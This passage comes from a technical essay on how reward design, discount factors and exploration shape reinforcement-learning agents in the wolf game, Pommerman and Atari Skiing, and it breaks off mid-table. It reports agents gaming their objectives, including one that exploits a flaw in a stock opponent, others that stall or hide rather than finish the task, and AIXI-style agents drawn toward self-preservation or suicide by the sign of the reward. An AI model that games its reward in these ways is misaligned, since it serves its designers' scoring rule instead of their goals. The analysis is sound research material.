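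Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, found a similar trap in a much-studied control problem, balancing a pendulum upright. Their controller is penalized for the pendulum's angle from the vertical and for the effort it applies. It has only one adjustable number, so they could plot the total penalty for every possible policy. The plot has two low points, one where the controller balances the pendulum and one where it applies almost no force and lets the pendulum hang down, which avoids nearly all of the effort penalty. A simulated human body has an equivalent policy, lying on the ground, and Hämäläinen and colleagues remark that it is easy to produce by setting the effort penalty too high.

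Hämäläinen and colleagues also found that local optima became more pronounced in longer episodes, because a badly controlled pendulum has more time to accumulate penalties. They suggest that this is why it can help to train with a short horizon first and lengthen it gradually. The wolf game also has no trap if chases last less than 10 seconds, because even a hopeless chase loses fewer points than hitting the boulder. The wolf's designers could have done something similar by placing the sheep close to the wolf in early games and further away as the wolf improved.

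### A bad reward or too little training?

Many people who read about the wolf blamed the reward. Sdust, one of the game's designers, replied in a video on Bilibili that the main problem was too few training iterations. The wolf's hunting improved once the designers trained it longer.

The arithmetic supports one of Sdust's points, that the reward wasn't misspecified, because a wolf scores more by hunting well than by hitting the boulder. A wolf that catches a sheep in 30 seconds earns 7 points without discounting, 8 more than a wolf that hits the boulder. If the designers kept the same reward during the longer training, the wolf's eventual success also shows that an agent could learn to hunt from that reward.

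But longer training helps only if the wolf still chases sheep now and then. Suppose random actions lead to a chase in 1 per cent of games and 5 per cent of those chases succeed, so the wolf catches one sheep in every 2,000 games. If an iteration means one game, which ChinAI's account doesn't specify, 20,000 iterations would give the wolf only about ten catches to learn from. Ten times as much training would give it a hundred, perhaps enough for its hunting to improve. On this reading, the wolf had an exploration problem that more games could fix. But the evidence for this is weak, because the account includes no catch rates and it is unclear how many times the designers repeated the training.

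The critics were right that the reward made the problem much worse than it needed to be. With a time penalty of 0.01 points per second, the wolf would lose only 0.6 points in a 60-second chase, so even a wolf that never caught anything would score better by chasing than by dying. More generally, dying is never worthwhile if its penalty is larger than all the time penalties the wolf could still receive. The designers could also have raised the boulder's penalty above 6 points, or let the wolf lose its point and keep playing. However, with a larger penalty, a beginner may learn to avoid a useful action because it has often ended in death, as in Pommerman, where an agent can blow itself up with its own bomb.

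The wolf's designers wanted it to catch sheep, and neither penalty was part of that goal. They added the penalties because they believed a good hunter is quick and avoids boulders. This mixes means and ends, which Marklund and colleagues warn about. The belief was reasonable, but a wolf still learning to hunt could not yet do so quickly or without hitting boulders.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

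The wolf is one case of a more general result. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied how an ideal agent would treat its own death. They focus mainly on AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run AIXI itself. They define death as the point after which the agent no longer observes or acts. They prove that for an agent that maximises expected return, dying has the same value as entering a state it can never leave and where every reward is 0.

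So an agent prefers death if the alternatives are worth less than 0 and avoids it if they are worth more. Martin and colleagues prove that if all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will choose certain death whenever it can. If no reward is negative and some action leads to a positive return, the agent will avoid certain death.

This is surprising because adding the same number to every reward normally makes no difference. In a game that never ends, adding b to every reward raises the return of every policy by b/(1−γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. But if a policy ends the game after n steps, its return rises by only

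b(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ)

A positive b therefore favours policies that keep the game going, while a negative b favours ones that end it. Subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1 turns Martin and colleagues' agent from self-preserving to self-destructive, unless the designer also changes the value of death.

The theorems don't apply directly to the wolf, because catching a sheep gives a positive reward and hitting the boulder loses 1 point. But a wolf that has never caught a sheep has received only negative rewards. Such a wolf is better off hitting the boulder, which ends the game, if it would lose more than 1 point by staying.

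Rewarding the wolves for staying alive would create a different problem. Suppose the designers replaced the time penalty with a bonus of 0.1 points per second, and catching a sheep ended the game. At γ = 0.999, a wolf that stayed alive forever would earn 100 points, while one that caught the sheep at once would earn about 10. The best policy would be never to catch the sheep, which is close to what happened in CoastRunners.

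Unlike an agent that already knows its environment, AIXI has to learn about it. Martin and colleagues also found that the longer AIXI survives, the more certain it becomes that its current course of action is safe, even if the real danger stays the same. Only its own death could correct this belief, and it can't learn after dying. Game-playing agents don't have this problem because their designers restart the game after each death and train them on what happened, so the wolf could learn from dying in thousands of games.

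Martin and colleagues end their paper by tentatively proposing negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent with such rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it could, so it might never become dangerously capable. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that real agents may behave differently from their ideal ones.

Their result helps explain the common practice of *early termination*, which means ending a training episode as soon as it goes wrong, for example when a simulated body falls over. The practice might seem risky, since hitting a boulder also ended the wolf's episode, with bad results. But Hämäläinen and colleagues report that early termination generally makes movement problems easier to learn.

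The sign of the reward can account for the difference. Hämäläinen and colleagues formulate their pendulum problem in two ways. The first penalizes the controller by α² + τ² at each step, where α is the angle from the vertical and τ is the force applied. If the episode ended when the pendulum fell, a controller that couldn't balance it could reduce its total penalty by letting it fall quickly. The second gives the controller a reward of e^(−α²) + e^(−τ²), which is always positive and reaches its maximum of 2 when the pendulum stands upright with no force applied. With this reward, a controller that let the pendulum fall would lose all later rewards. Early termination therefore discourages failure if the remaining steps would earn reward, and encourages it if they could only add penalties.

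### Rewards that work with only one discount factor

The wolf receives a large reward for a catch, a penalty for a collision, and a small penalty for each second of delay. Each value looks sensible on its own, but ten seconds of delay add up to the same penalty as a collision. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that experts often make this kind of mistake.

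Thirty people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning had an hour to design a reward for a simple game called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner of a small grid and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its task is to stay fed for as many of the game's 200 steps as possible. The participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, including γ.

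Just over half of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Most of them, 83 per cent, had judged how good each situation seemed by itself, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty and 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink for the whole game. The agent remains hungry, but it keeps collecting the 0.3 points without walking to the food.

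Booth and colleagues also tested how much a reward function's success depends on the discount factor. They chose each of the four rewards from nine values between −1 and 1 and removed the combinations that obviously favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196 reward functions. For each reward function, they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 games at each of three discount factors (γ = 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5). They then ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training.

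The rankings were almost unrelated. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Here it was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. Changing the learning rate, the α in the update rule, gave a correlation of 0.11.

One reward function gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Booth and colleagues used it to train another 1,000 agents at each of two discount factors. At γ = 0.8, the average agent spent between about 87,000 and 102,000 of its 400,000 training steps without hunger. At γ = 0.99, it spent between about 5,000 and 20,000. As in the CoastRunners example, agents did worse with a higher γ.

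Booth and colleagues call such a reward function overfitted, meaning that it works with the settings its designer used but not with others. The low correlations may exaggerate the problem a little, because the rankings include many poor reward functions, whose order could easily change by chance with only ten agents for each. But the best reward functions didn't transfer well either. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the best one for a given setting did significantly better than one of the top three from a different setting.

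The choice of algorithm also mattered. Booth and colleagues tested 107 expert-written reward functions with Q-learning and three neural-network methods. With one function, agents trained using DDQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, accumulated an average of 232,055 steps without hunger, while those trained using A2C, an actor–critic method, accumulated only 107. Each average is over ten agents, each trained for a million steps.

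Some of the experts had discarded good reward functions for this reason. Of the 22 who tried more than one reward function and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier written a function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. With DDQN, one participant's discarded function led to 138,092 steps without hunger, and the submitted one led to 1,031.

All these results come from a single small game, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. In this game, though, the extra rewards were often unnecessary. Every algorithm available to the experts could learn from the true score alone, but 97 per cent of the experts added other rewards to it. With both A2C and PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, the best of the 107 reward functions was the true score, which gives 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step.

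## Pommerman: agents that never lay a bomb

Agents in Pommerman give up bombs, their only weapon, much as the wolf gave up hunting because a beginner fails at it too often. *Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) introduced this research version of the Nintendo game Bomberman to test programs that play with and against one another. Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, with walls around them. Bombs destroy the wooden walls but not the rigid ones. About half of the wooden walls hide a power-up, such as an extra bomb, a longer blast or the ability to kick bombs. On each step, an agent moves in one of four directions, stays put or lays a bomb.

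A bomb explodes ten steps after an agent lays it and kills any agent in its flames, including the one that laid it. The flames form a cross that at first reaches one square in each direction. The last survivor wins in the free-for-all version, while in the team version agents in opposite corners play together against the other two. A game can last 800 steps, and the reward comes only at the end, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Researchers differ on whether a draw should count as 0 or −1.

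An agent has to lay bombs to get out of its corner and to kill opponents. Resnick and colleagues warn that agents tend to settle on never laying one, because that keeps them from blowing themselves up. Standard deep Q-learning and PPO failed to learn to beat SimpleAgent, the rule-based opponent that comes with the game, without a shaped reward and very large batches of training data. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) also describes never laying bombs as a local optimum that agents commonly learn.

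A program can fail to lay bombs even if it was never trained on a reward. In *CATArena* (2025), language models wrote programs to play Pommerman, and almost all of the programs failed. Some wandered about without laying bombs, some blew themselves up and some stood still. So knowing that an agent never lays bombs isn't enough to identify the cause.

The reward for winning isn't misspecified by the definition used so far, since a competent player who uses bombs wins games, while one who hides can at best draw against a competent opponent. But a beginner may do better by hiding. Suppose that a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, that hiding always leads to a draw, and that an agent that fights wins with probability w and otherwise loses. The expected undiscounted return from fighting is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, so fighting is better than hiding only if the agent wins more than half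 the time.

Discounting largely undoes the effect of counting a draw as −1, which would otherwise make hiding score no better than losing. At γ = 0.9, a penalty 800 steps away has practically no weight at the start of the game. Even at γ = 0.999, it counts as only −0.45, while death in the first few steps counts as almost −1.

### Why random play makes bombs so deadly

In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated how likely an untrained agent is to die from its own bomb. They assume that the agent has just laid its only bomb and picks at random among the other five actions for nine steps, while nothing else on the board moves. This gives 5⁹, or 1,953,125, equally likely sequences of actions.

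To find out where these sequences lead, Gao and colleagues count routes one step at a time. To count the ways to reach a square in t steps, they take every square from which one action leads there and add up the ways to reach those squares in t − 1 steps. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, and an agent that has stepped off the bomb can't step back on. Dividing the counts after nine steps by 5⁹ gives the probability of being on each square. Adding up the probabilities for the squares in flames gives the probability of suicide.

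On a typical starting board, an agent that lays a bomb and then moves at random dies with probability 0.38, 0.38, 0.39 or 0.46, depending on which corner it starts in. Safety may be only two moves away, one step along and one around a corner, but the agent keeps bumping into walls and stays close to the bomb. Even in the middle of an empty board, the best possible case, it dies with probability 0.16.

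An agent may need to lay about eight bombs to clear a path to its opponents. If each bomb kills it 40 per cent of the time, it survives all eight with probability 0.6⁸, which is under 2 per cent. In the best case, where it survives each bomb with probability 0.84, its chance of surviving all eight is 0.84⁸, or about 25 per cent. Surviving them brings no reward in itself, since the agent still has to kill its opponents. If a draw counts as 0, fighting beats hiding only when the agent survives each bomb with a probability of at least 0.92, even assuming it always wins after surviving all eight.

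In the worst case, the agent lays a bomb at the closed end of a corridor with wooden walls on both sides, and the blast reaches the corridor's whole length. The agent then has to make the one correct move nine times in a row, so only one of the 5⁹ possible sequences is safe. An agent that moved at random would survive, on average, one in almost two million such bombs.

These figures are for a simplified game. In the full game, flames last two steps, so an agent that has just escaped can still walk into them, and opponents lay bombs too. But each explosion also clears some wood, which makes the next escape easier. The chance of survival in the full game may therefore differ from 2 per cent, but it is probably still low.

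### Taking away the suicidal moves

Gao and colleagues next tested whether removing these deaths would let an agent learn. They made the task as easy as they could by using opponents that never moved, so the agent only had to blast its way to them and kill them. They trained it with PPO (γ = 0.9, λ = 0.95) and added small rewards to guide it: 0.01 for destroying a piece of wood or picking up a power-up, 0.001 for entering a square it hadn't visited recently, and 0.5 for killing an opponent.

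The success rate stayed at zero through 5,000 iterations of 80 games each, a total of 400,000 games in five days. The extra rewards were too small to offset the risk of dying. Destroying one piece of wood earned 0.01 points, while a 40 per cent risk of death reduced the expected reward by 0.4 points. Both took effect at the same moment, so discounting affected them equally.

Gao and colleagues then added *action pruning*, a check that removes suicidal actions before the agent chooses. For each action, a short search finds the fewest steps from the resulting square to one outside the reach of any blast. If a bomb would explode before the agent could get there, the program forbids the action. The search assumes that bombs and opponents stay still, so it can make mistakes when they move. The agent learns as usual which of the remaining actions to take.

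With pruning, PPO learned both the free-for-all and the team version of the task. The trained agents were then tested against SimpleAgent, which they had never played against. In three sets of 100 free-for-all games against three copies of SimpleAgent, they won 43, 40 and 42. A player of equal strength would win about 25. In the team version, they won 69, 65 and 76.

The reward, the discount factor and the learning algorithm stayed the same, so none of them made the task impossible to learn. The result suggests an exploration failure, with agents dying before they could find out what bombs are good for. But the experiment can't separate exploration from credit assignment, because pruning both kept agents alive long enough to reach an opponent and removed the deaths that had taught them not to lay bombs.

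In *Backplay*, Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) still let the agent make suicidal moves and changed only where its games began. They recorded games by a strong program and started the agent within 32 steps of the end. During training, they gradually moved the starting point back until the agent played whole games. Its opponents were three copies of the program that had won an earlier Pommerman competition, and its only reward was 1 for a win and −1 for anything else.

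PPO learned nothing of note when it started from the normal position or from random points in the recorded games. With Backplay, it soundly beat all three opponents and learned to lay a bomb and kick it at them, which no earlier competitor had done. In one experiment, agents trained on 100 boards won 416 of 1,000 games on ten new boards, though their success rate ranged from 18 to 85 per cent across boards.

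An agent can learn to use bombs from wins and losses alone if it first practises in situations it has some chance of winning. Starting near the end of a game also shortens the time between laying a bomb and the game's result, so Backplay, like pruning, makes both exploration and credit assignment easier.

### Blaming the bomb or the moves after it

Suppose an agent lays a bomb and dies ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the penalty of −1 has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, in the return for laying the bomb. Generalized advantage estimation also multiplies by λ at each step. With λ = 0.95, the weight is 0.855¹⁰, or about 0.21, unless the critic's estimates have already fallen before the explosion. The last move before the explosion has a weight of 1, almost five times as much.

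When an agent is killed by its own bomb, the mistake was in the moves that followed, since a good player might have laid the same bomb and walked away. But the advantage of an action depends on how the agent will play afterwards, and for an agent that moves at random, laying a bomb is a bad choice. An accurate critic would lower its estimate as soon as the agent laid the bomb, and training would discourage bombs even faster. A method that carries a delayed penalty back to the action that caused it, like those researchers have tried on the Atari game Skiing, could have the same effect.

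Pommerman differs from the key and the door, where a better critic helped because the early action was already good under the agent's existing policy. In Pommerman, the agent has to learn to escape its bombs before it stops laying them. As it lays fewer bombs, it gets less practice at escaping, just as the wolf had fewer chances to improve its hunting when it ran into the boulder more often.

A very low discount factor might help. At γ = 0.5, the penalty for dying has a weight of only about 0.001 for a bomb laid ten steps before the death, but 0.25 for a move made two steps before it. The agent would learn to get out of the way of explosions, but would barely be discouraged from laying bombs.

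### Navocado's growing horizon

Peng, Pang and colleagues (2018), in *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman*, started their agent, Navocado, with exactly this discount factor. Navocado came first among the learning agents in the team competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2018. It trained with an actor–critic method in a population of agents that played against one another. Whenever an agent's performance stopped improving, the program raised its discount factor by the rule

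γ ← γ + (1−γ)α

Here α is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the increase, not the step size from the earlier update rules. Each increase multiplies the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), by 1/(1−α). With α = 0.5, for example, the horizon doubles every time:

| Increases so far | γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a death 10 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 |
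| 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 8 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 16 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.969 | 32 | 0.73 |

Raising γ during training gives the agent a long time to practise escaping before a death counts heavily against the bomb that caused it. Peng and colleagues don't make this argument, but their observations fit it. Agents tended to learn quick reactions, such as escaping from an explosion, when γ was smaller, and skills with more delayed benefits, such as walking across the board to pick up a power-up, when it was larger. OpenAI also raised γ during training in Dota 2, though from a much higher starting value.

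Navocado learned its skills in four stages. It first learned to hide from explosions and pick up power-ups already in view. After Peng and colleagues added a reward for power-ups, it began to blow up wooden walls to find more. They then replaced its SimpleAgent teammate with another learning agent, and it became better at escaping. Finally, they allowed it to kick bombs, and it attacked more, which shortened the average game from about 500 steps to 400.

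The order mattered. Agents that hadn't learned basic skills early on, such as laying a bomb next to a wooden wall, could still learn advanced ones later, such as kicking bombs or luring an opponent into its own explosion. But they never learned the basic skills, even when Peng and colleagues reset the discount factor γ to its initial value. This looks like an exploration failure, because an agent that has stopped laying bombs beside walls never learns what they do there, whatever its discount factor.

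It is hard to tell how much of Navocado's success came from the schedule, since the rewards, the teammate and the permitted moves also changed between stages. Peng and colleagues had also replaced the game's six ordinary actions, because they expected agents using them to stop laying bombs. Navocado chose either to lay a bomb or to go to one of the board's 121 squares, and a path-finding program worked out the route. An untrained agent choosing evenly among these 122 options would lay far fewer bombs than one choosing evenly among six, and so would kill itself less often.

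Using a high discount factor from the start doesn't remove the problem. Kartal and colleagues used γ = 0.999, at which a death ten steps later keeps 99 per cent of its weight, and their standard actor–critic agents still learned slowly on a small two-player board. The agents learned faster when one of the 24 parallel copies chose its moves by a short look-ahead search and training made the network imitate those moves. The search gave the learning agent examples of how to survive a bomb, but it wasn't a good player on its own. In *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019), it mostly avoided suicide but often failed to kill even an opponent that stood still.

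### Rewards for doing nothing

If the last opponent blows itself up, the surviving agent receives a reward of 1 whatever it was doing. Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Skynet*, call such rewards *deceptive*. Their agent Skynet, which used a simple form of action pruning, came second to Navocado among the learning agents in the 2018 competition. RBC Borealis, the research institute that built Skynet, calls a win through an opponent's suicide a false positive and a loss through the agent's own suicide a false negative. Both discourage the agent from laying bombs, since the first rewards it for hiding and the second punishes it for laying them.

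The student project *Solving Pommerman with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents on boards of different sizes against an opponent that acted at random. The students were surprised that the agents learned faster on the larger boards. Replays showed that the agents had learned to retreat to a corner and wait for the opponent to blow itself up. This was easier on a larger board, where the opponent was less likely to lay a bomb near them. The learning curves alone would have suggested that larger boards were better for training.

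In the team version, credit can also go to the wrong agent, because both teammates receive the same reward. Gao and colleagues describe a game in which one Skynet agent kills an opponent and then itself, and its teammate kills the other opponent. Both agents receive a reward of 1, so training reinforces the suicide. Training also reinforces waiting in a corner if the agent's teammate kills both opponents in the meantime.

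*Difference rewards* are one remedy. If G is the team's reward and G₋ᵢ is the reward the team would have received without agent i's actions, agent i receives

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw counts as 0, and the team wins. An agent that waited in a corner gets 1 − 1 = 0, because its teammate would have won anyway. The teammate gets 1 − 0 = 1 if the game would have been a draw without it.

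Calculating G₋ᵢ exactly would require replaying the game without the agent's actions, and Pommerman doesn't record whose bomb killed whom. For Skynet, Gao and colleagues used a rough substitute. If a team won, any of its agents that had died received 0.5 instead of 1. Agents also gained 0.5 when an enemy died and lost 0.5 when a teammate died.

RBC Borealis reports that this improved play but had side effects. An agent could no longer learn to sacrifice itself for the team, and one that killed an opponent and died fighting the other received less reward than a teammate that had only survived. The student project also found that Skynet agents stopped laying bombs once a teammate had died. The students suspected that the team rewards caused this but found no way to correct it.

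### Beating the stock opponent without a bomb

Some agents that never lay bombs win most of their games. RBC Borealis found that agents it trained against SimpleAgent had learned to exploit a flaw in it. After SimpleAgent lays a bomb, it tries to step away to a neighbouring square. The learning agent moves to the same square at the same moment, and under the game's rules, both return to where they were. This repeats until the bomb explodes and kills SimpleAgent.

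RBC Borealis calls the policy optimal against this opponent, since it wins without the risk of laying a bomb. But the agent has overfitted to its training opponent. The policy depends on a mistake that other opponents don't make, and an agent that never lays bombs is an easy target for them. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which exploited the scoring rules, this agent exploits the choice of opponent, under scoring rules that do reward what the designers wanted.

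*Know your Enemy* (Weil, Czech and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of this kind of overfitting. Its agents combined a neural network with a look-ahead search. The network first learned from recorded games, then improved by reinforcement learning against a faster version of SimpleAgent. Over 50 rounds of training, one type of agent raised its win rate from 80 to 90 per cent while it largely stopped moving and waited for its opponents to make mistakes. Weil and colleagues used neither discounting nor shaping rewards, so a short horizon can't explain the passivity.

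They then tested agents against the official game's original SimpleAgent, which behaves a little differently. The table compares the network before and after 15 rounds of reinforcement learning, with the same search in both cases.

| Opponent | Training | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version used in training | Recorded games only | 78% | 7% | 15% |
| Version used in training | With reinforcement learning | 94% | 2% | 4% |
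| Original version | Recorded games only | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Original version | With reinforcement learning | 65% | 30% | 5% |

Reinforcement learning raised the win rate against the training opponent by 16 percentage points but lowered it by 13 points against the original version. The agents drew more games against the original version but didn't lose more, as one would expect from a player that waits for a mistake. The win rate against the original version varied considerably between the five trained networks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

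Gao and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of overfitting by choosing opponents that couldn't blow themselves up. Skynet trained first against agents that stood still and then against agents that moved at random, avoided explosions and never laid bombs. To win, it had to kill its opponents itself, which was much harder. It won about 70 per cent of its games against the stationary agents but never reached 20 per cent against the moving ones, and almost all the other games were draws.

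Skynet also won about 70 per cent of its games against a team of SimpleAgents, but only about 10 per cent against CautiousTeam. The CautiousTeam agents are copies of SimpleAgent, except that they lay a bomb only when it is certain to kill an opponent. Many of the games Skynet didn't win against CautiousTeam were draws. In the competition itself, Skynet came fifth overall and CautiousTeam seventh.

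SimpleAgent's weakness as a test explains the gap between 70 and 10 per cent better than overfitting does, because Skynet hadn't trained against SimpleAgent. SimpleAgent loses games through its own reckless use of bombs, and removing that one fault made it far harder to beat. A high win rate against it is therefore weak evidence that an agent can attack.

### A bonus for bombs that fades away

A designer could also pay the agent for every bomb it lays. The obvious danger is that the agent, like the boat, will keep collecting the bonus instead of trying to win. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, avoided this by reducing the bonus as the agent improved. Its reward at each step was

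r = αe + (1−α)R

where e is 0.005 for laying a bomb and 0.1 for picking up a power-up, and R is the reward from the game's result, including 1 for each dead enemy and −1 for the agent's own death. The weight α, which again has a new meaning, is 1 − tanh(1.2x), where x is the average number of enemies that die per game.

A beginner has x = 0 and α = 1, so it is rewarded for laying bombs and not penalized when one of them kills it, though it loses the chance to earn more bonuses. With one enemy death per game, α falls to 0.17, and with two it falls to 0.02. An agent that laid a bomb every ten steps for a whole game would collect 0.4 points in bonuses when α = 1, but only about 0.07 once it was killing one enemy per game. Each further kill would then earn about 0.83.

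The agent played first against opponents that stood still, then against ones that moved and finally against ones that also laid bombs. It moved on to the next kind once it won 55 per cent of its games. It played worse for a while after each change, which automatically raised the bonus and encouraged it to use bombs again. For comparison, Huynh and colleagues trained an agent whose bonus shrank on a fixed timetable. It learned to beat the opponents that stood still but never those that moved, because the bonus didn't rise again when the agent needed it.

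After this, the agent trained without the bonus, on game results alone, against a mixed population of learning and rule-based agents. It beat Skynet in 96 per cent of games and Navocado in 88 per cent. It won only 30 per cent against dypm, which searches ahead, and less than 9 per cent against five other agents that search ahead or communicate with their teammates. According to Weil and colleagues, the winners of the 2018 competition searched more than ten steps ahead, far enough to cover a bomb's explosion before deciding whether to lay it.

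## Atari Skiing: a penalty that arrives only at the finish

In the Atari game Skiing, the penalty for a mistake can come more than a thousand steps later, whereas a bomb in Pommerman goes off ten steps after an agent lays it. The player steers a skier downhill through gates, each marked by two flags, and tries to reach the bottom quickly. The Farama Foundation's *Skiing*, the official description of the research version, lists seconds as the only reward, with five seconds added for each missed gate.

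According to an appendix to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), the agent loses a little reward at every step for elapsed time, but receives the five-second penalties for missed gates only when the skier reaches the finish. The score is the negative of the total time in hundredths of a second, so each missed gate subtracts 500 points. An agent that acts on every fourth frame loses about 6.7 points per step. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) also places the gate penalties at the finish, but describes the time penalty as arriving then too.

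Several well-known agents have done worse on Skiing than random play. The table includes Rainbow, an improved form of deep Q-learning, and MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model of the game. The scores for PPO and MuZero come from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023).

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Best possible | −3,272 |
| Average human | −4,337 |
| Rainbow | −12,958 |
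| Random play | −17,098 |
| Deep Q-learning | −29,751 |
| PPO | −29,926 |
| MuZero | −30,000 |

A near-perfect run takes about 500 steps, a random run takes about 1,300, and a run in which the skier slows down a lot takes about 4,500. The slow run lasts five minutes, which lowers the score by 30,000 points. The agents with the three lowest scores therefore appear to have hardly moved down the slope.

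Rainbow probably failed for a different reason, reward clipping. It clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so the final penalty counts no more than a single step of lost time, however many gates the skier missed. The best policy under the clipped reward is to go straight down and ignore the gates, which means the training software turned the game's sound reward into a misspecified one. Rainbow's score is consistent with this policy, since a 30-second run that missed all 20 gates would score about −13,000.

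### Why a beginner does better by never finishing

The table shows the discounted value of the 500-point penalty at the moment a skier misses a gate, 1,000 steps before the finish. It also shows the discounted loss from stalling forever, which is 6.67/(1−γ) points, and how many missed gates it would take for stalling to lose fewer discounted points than crossing a finish line one step away.

| γ | Weight of the penalty | Cost felt at the gate (points) | Cost of stalling for ever (points) | Missed gates that make stalling cheaper |
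|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.02 | 667 | 2 or more |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 184 | 6,667 | 14 or more |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 452 | 66,667 | 134 or more |

At γ = 0.99, missing a gate reduces the agent's return far less than losing one step of time. The agent also has almost no incentive to finish, because even a perfect 500-step run is worth only about 4 points more than stalling forever. At γ = 0.999, a skilled agent should finish, but a beginner may still do better by stalling. Random play loses about 8,700 points to time, so the rest of its score implies about 17 missed gates. Like the wolf that ran into the boulder, a beginner that stalls avoids an outcome that would be good for a more skilled agent.

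Stalling also makes the problem harder to solve. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* points out that γ should be at least about 0.998 to connect a missed gate with a finish 500 steps away. If the agent slows down to postpone the penalty, the run gets longer and γ has to be even higher.

### Why a high discount factor is not enough

Raising γ to 0.9999 leaves the penalty almost undiscounted at the missed gate, but the agent still receives only one total for all the gates. Suppose that a beginner misses each of the 20 gates half the time, independently of the others. Missing the first gate lowers the final score by 500 points, while the results at the other 19 gates vary the score with a standard deviation of about 1,090 points. The agent would need about 76 runs before the average difference between hitting and missing the first gate was twice its standard error. Even then,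 this comparison would not show which of the 25 or so moves before the gate determined whether the agent hit it.

A good critic would help, as in the corridor game, because the screen shows how many gates the skier has missed. But the critic first has to learn from the same noisy totals what that number means.

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. It learned 32 policies at once, each with its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and its own weight on a bonus for exploring. Before each game, a simple program chose which policy to play. Half the time it picked at random. Otherwise it picked the policy with the highest average score over the last 160 games, after adding a bonus for policies it had rarely tried. The program compared undiscounted scores, so a policy that heavily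 discounted later rewards gained no advantage from doing so.

On Skiing, Agent57 soon settled on a high discount factor and scored −4,203, just better than the average human. It needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute this to the noisier returns that a high discount factor produces. The exploration bonus doesn't seem to have been essential, since an agent that could also choose its discount factor but had no exploration bonus scored −3,851.

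The learning algorithm also affects the score. Deep Q-learning moves its estimates toward targets computed by an older copy of the same network, and errors can grow as the network and its copy are updated from each other. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* introduces C-DQN, which also measures the error against the network's current estimates and always reduces the larger of the two errors. With γ at about 0.9998, C-DQN scored −3,697 and used less than 0.1 per cent of Agent57's computation. Ordinary deep Q-learning scored −29,751 with otherwise the same settings. The comparison with Agent57 is less fair, because the settings for C-DQN were chosen to give a γ that suited Skiing.

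In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), MEME, a successor to Agent57, averaged −3,273 on Skiing after a billion frames, about one point short of the best possible score. Agent57 had reached only −25,261 after the same number of frames.

### Moving the penalty back to the gate

Designers who know that gates matter can move the penalty to the moment the agent misses one. They can do this with a shaping potential of −500 for each gate missed so far, reset to 0 at the finish. Without discounting, the agent would lose 500 points at each miss and get them back at the finish, where they would cancel the game's own penalty. But this would not stop an agent with γ = 0.99 from stalling. After missing two gates, it would gain 10 points per step from the shaping term by waiting, more than the 6.7 it would lose for the time taken.

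Researchers have also replaced the reward. *HackAtari* (2024) gives an example that rewards the agent only for passing gates, which removes the reason to hurry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) rewards the skier's orientation and speed and adds 100,000 points whenever the score counter changes. It trains agents on this reward but tests them on the original, a sensible precaution because neither replacement guarantees the same best policy as the original.

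### RUDDER: rewarding changes in the predicted score

RUDDER is meant for cases in which designers don't know which events matter. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, turn the search for those events into a prediction problem. The method has four steps:

1. The agent plays, and the program stores whole games with their final scores.
2. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, learns to predict the final score at every point in a game.
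3. The reward for each step becomes the change in this prediction since the step before.
4. Any difference between the last prediction and the true score becomes one extra reward at the end.

Suppose a course has three gates, every run takes 30 seconds, which subtracts 3,000 points from the score, and the skier misses each gate half the time. Before the start, a perfect predictor would estimate an average of 1.5 missed gates and a score of −3,750. In one run, the skier misses only the second gate.

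| Event | Predicted final score | New reward |
|---|---|---|
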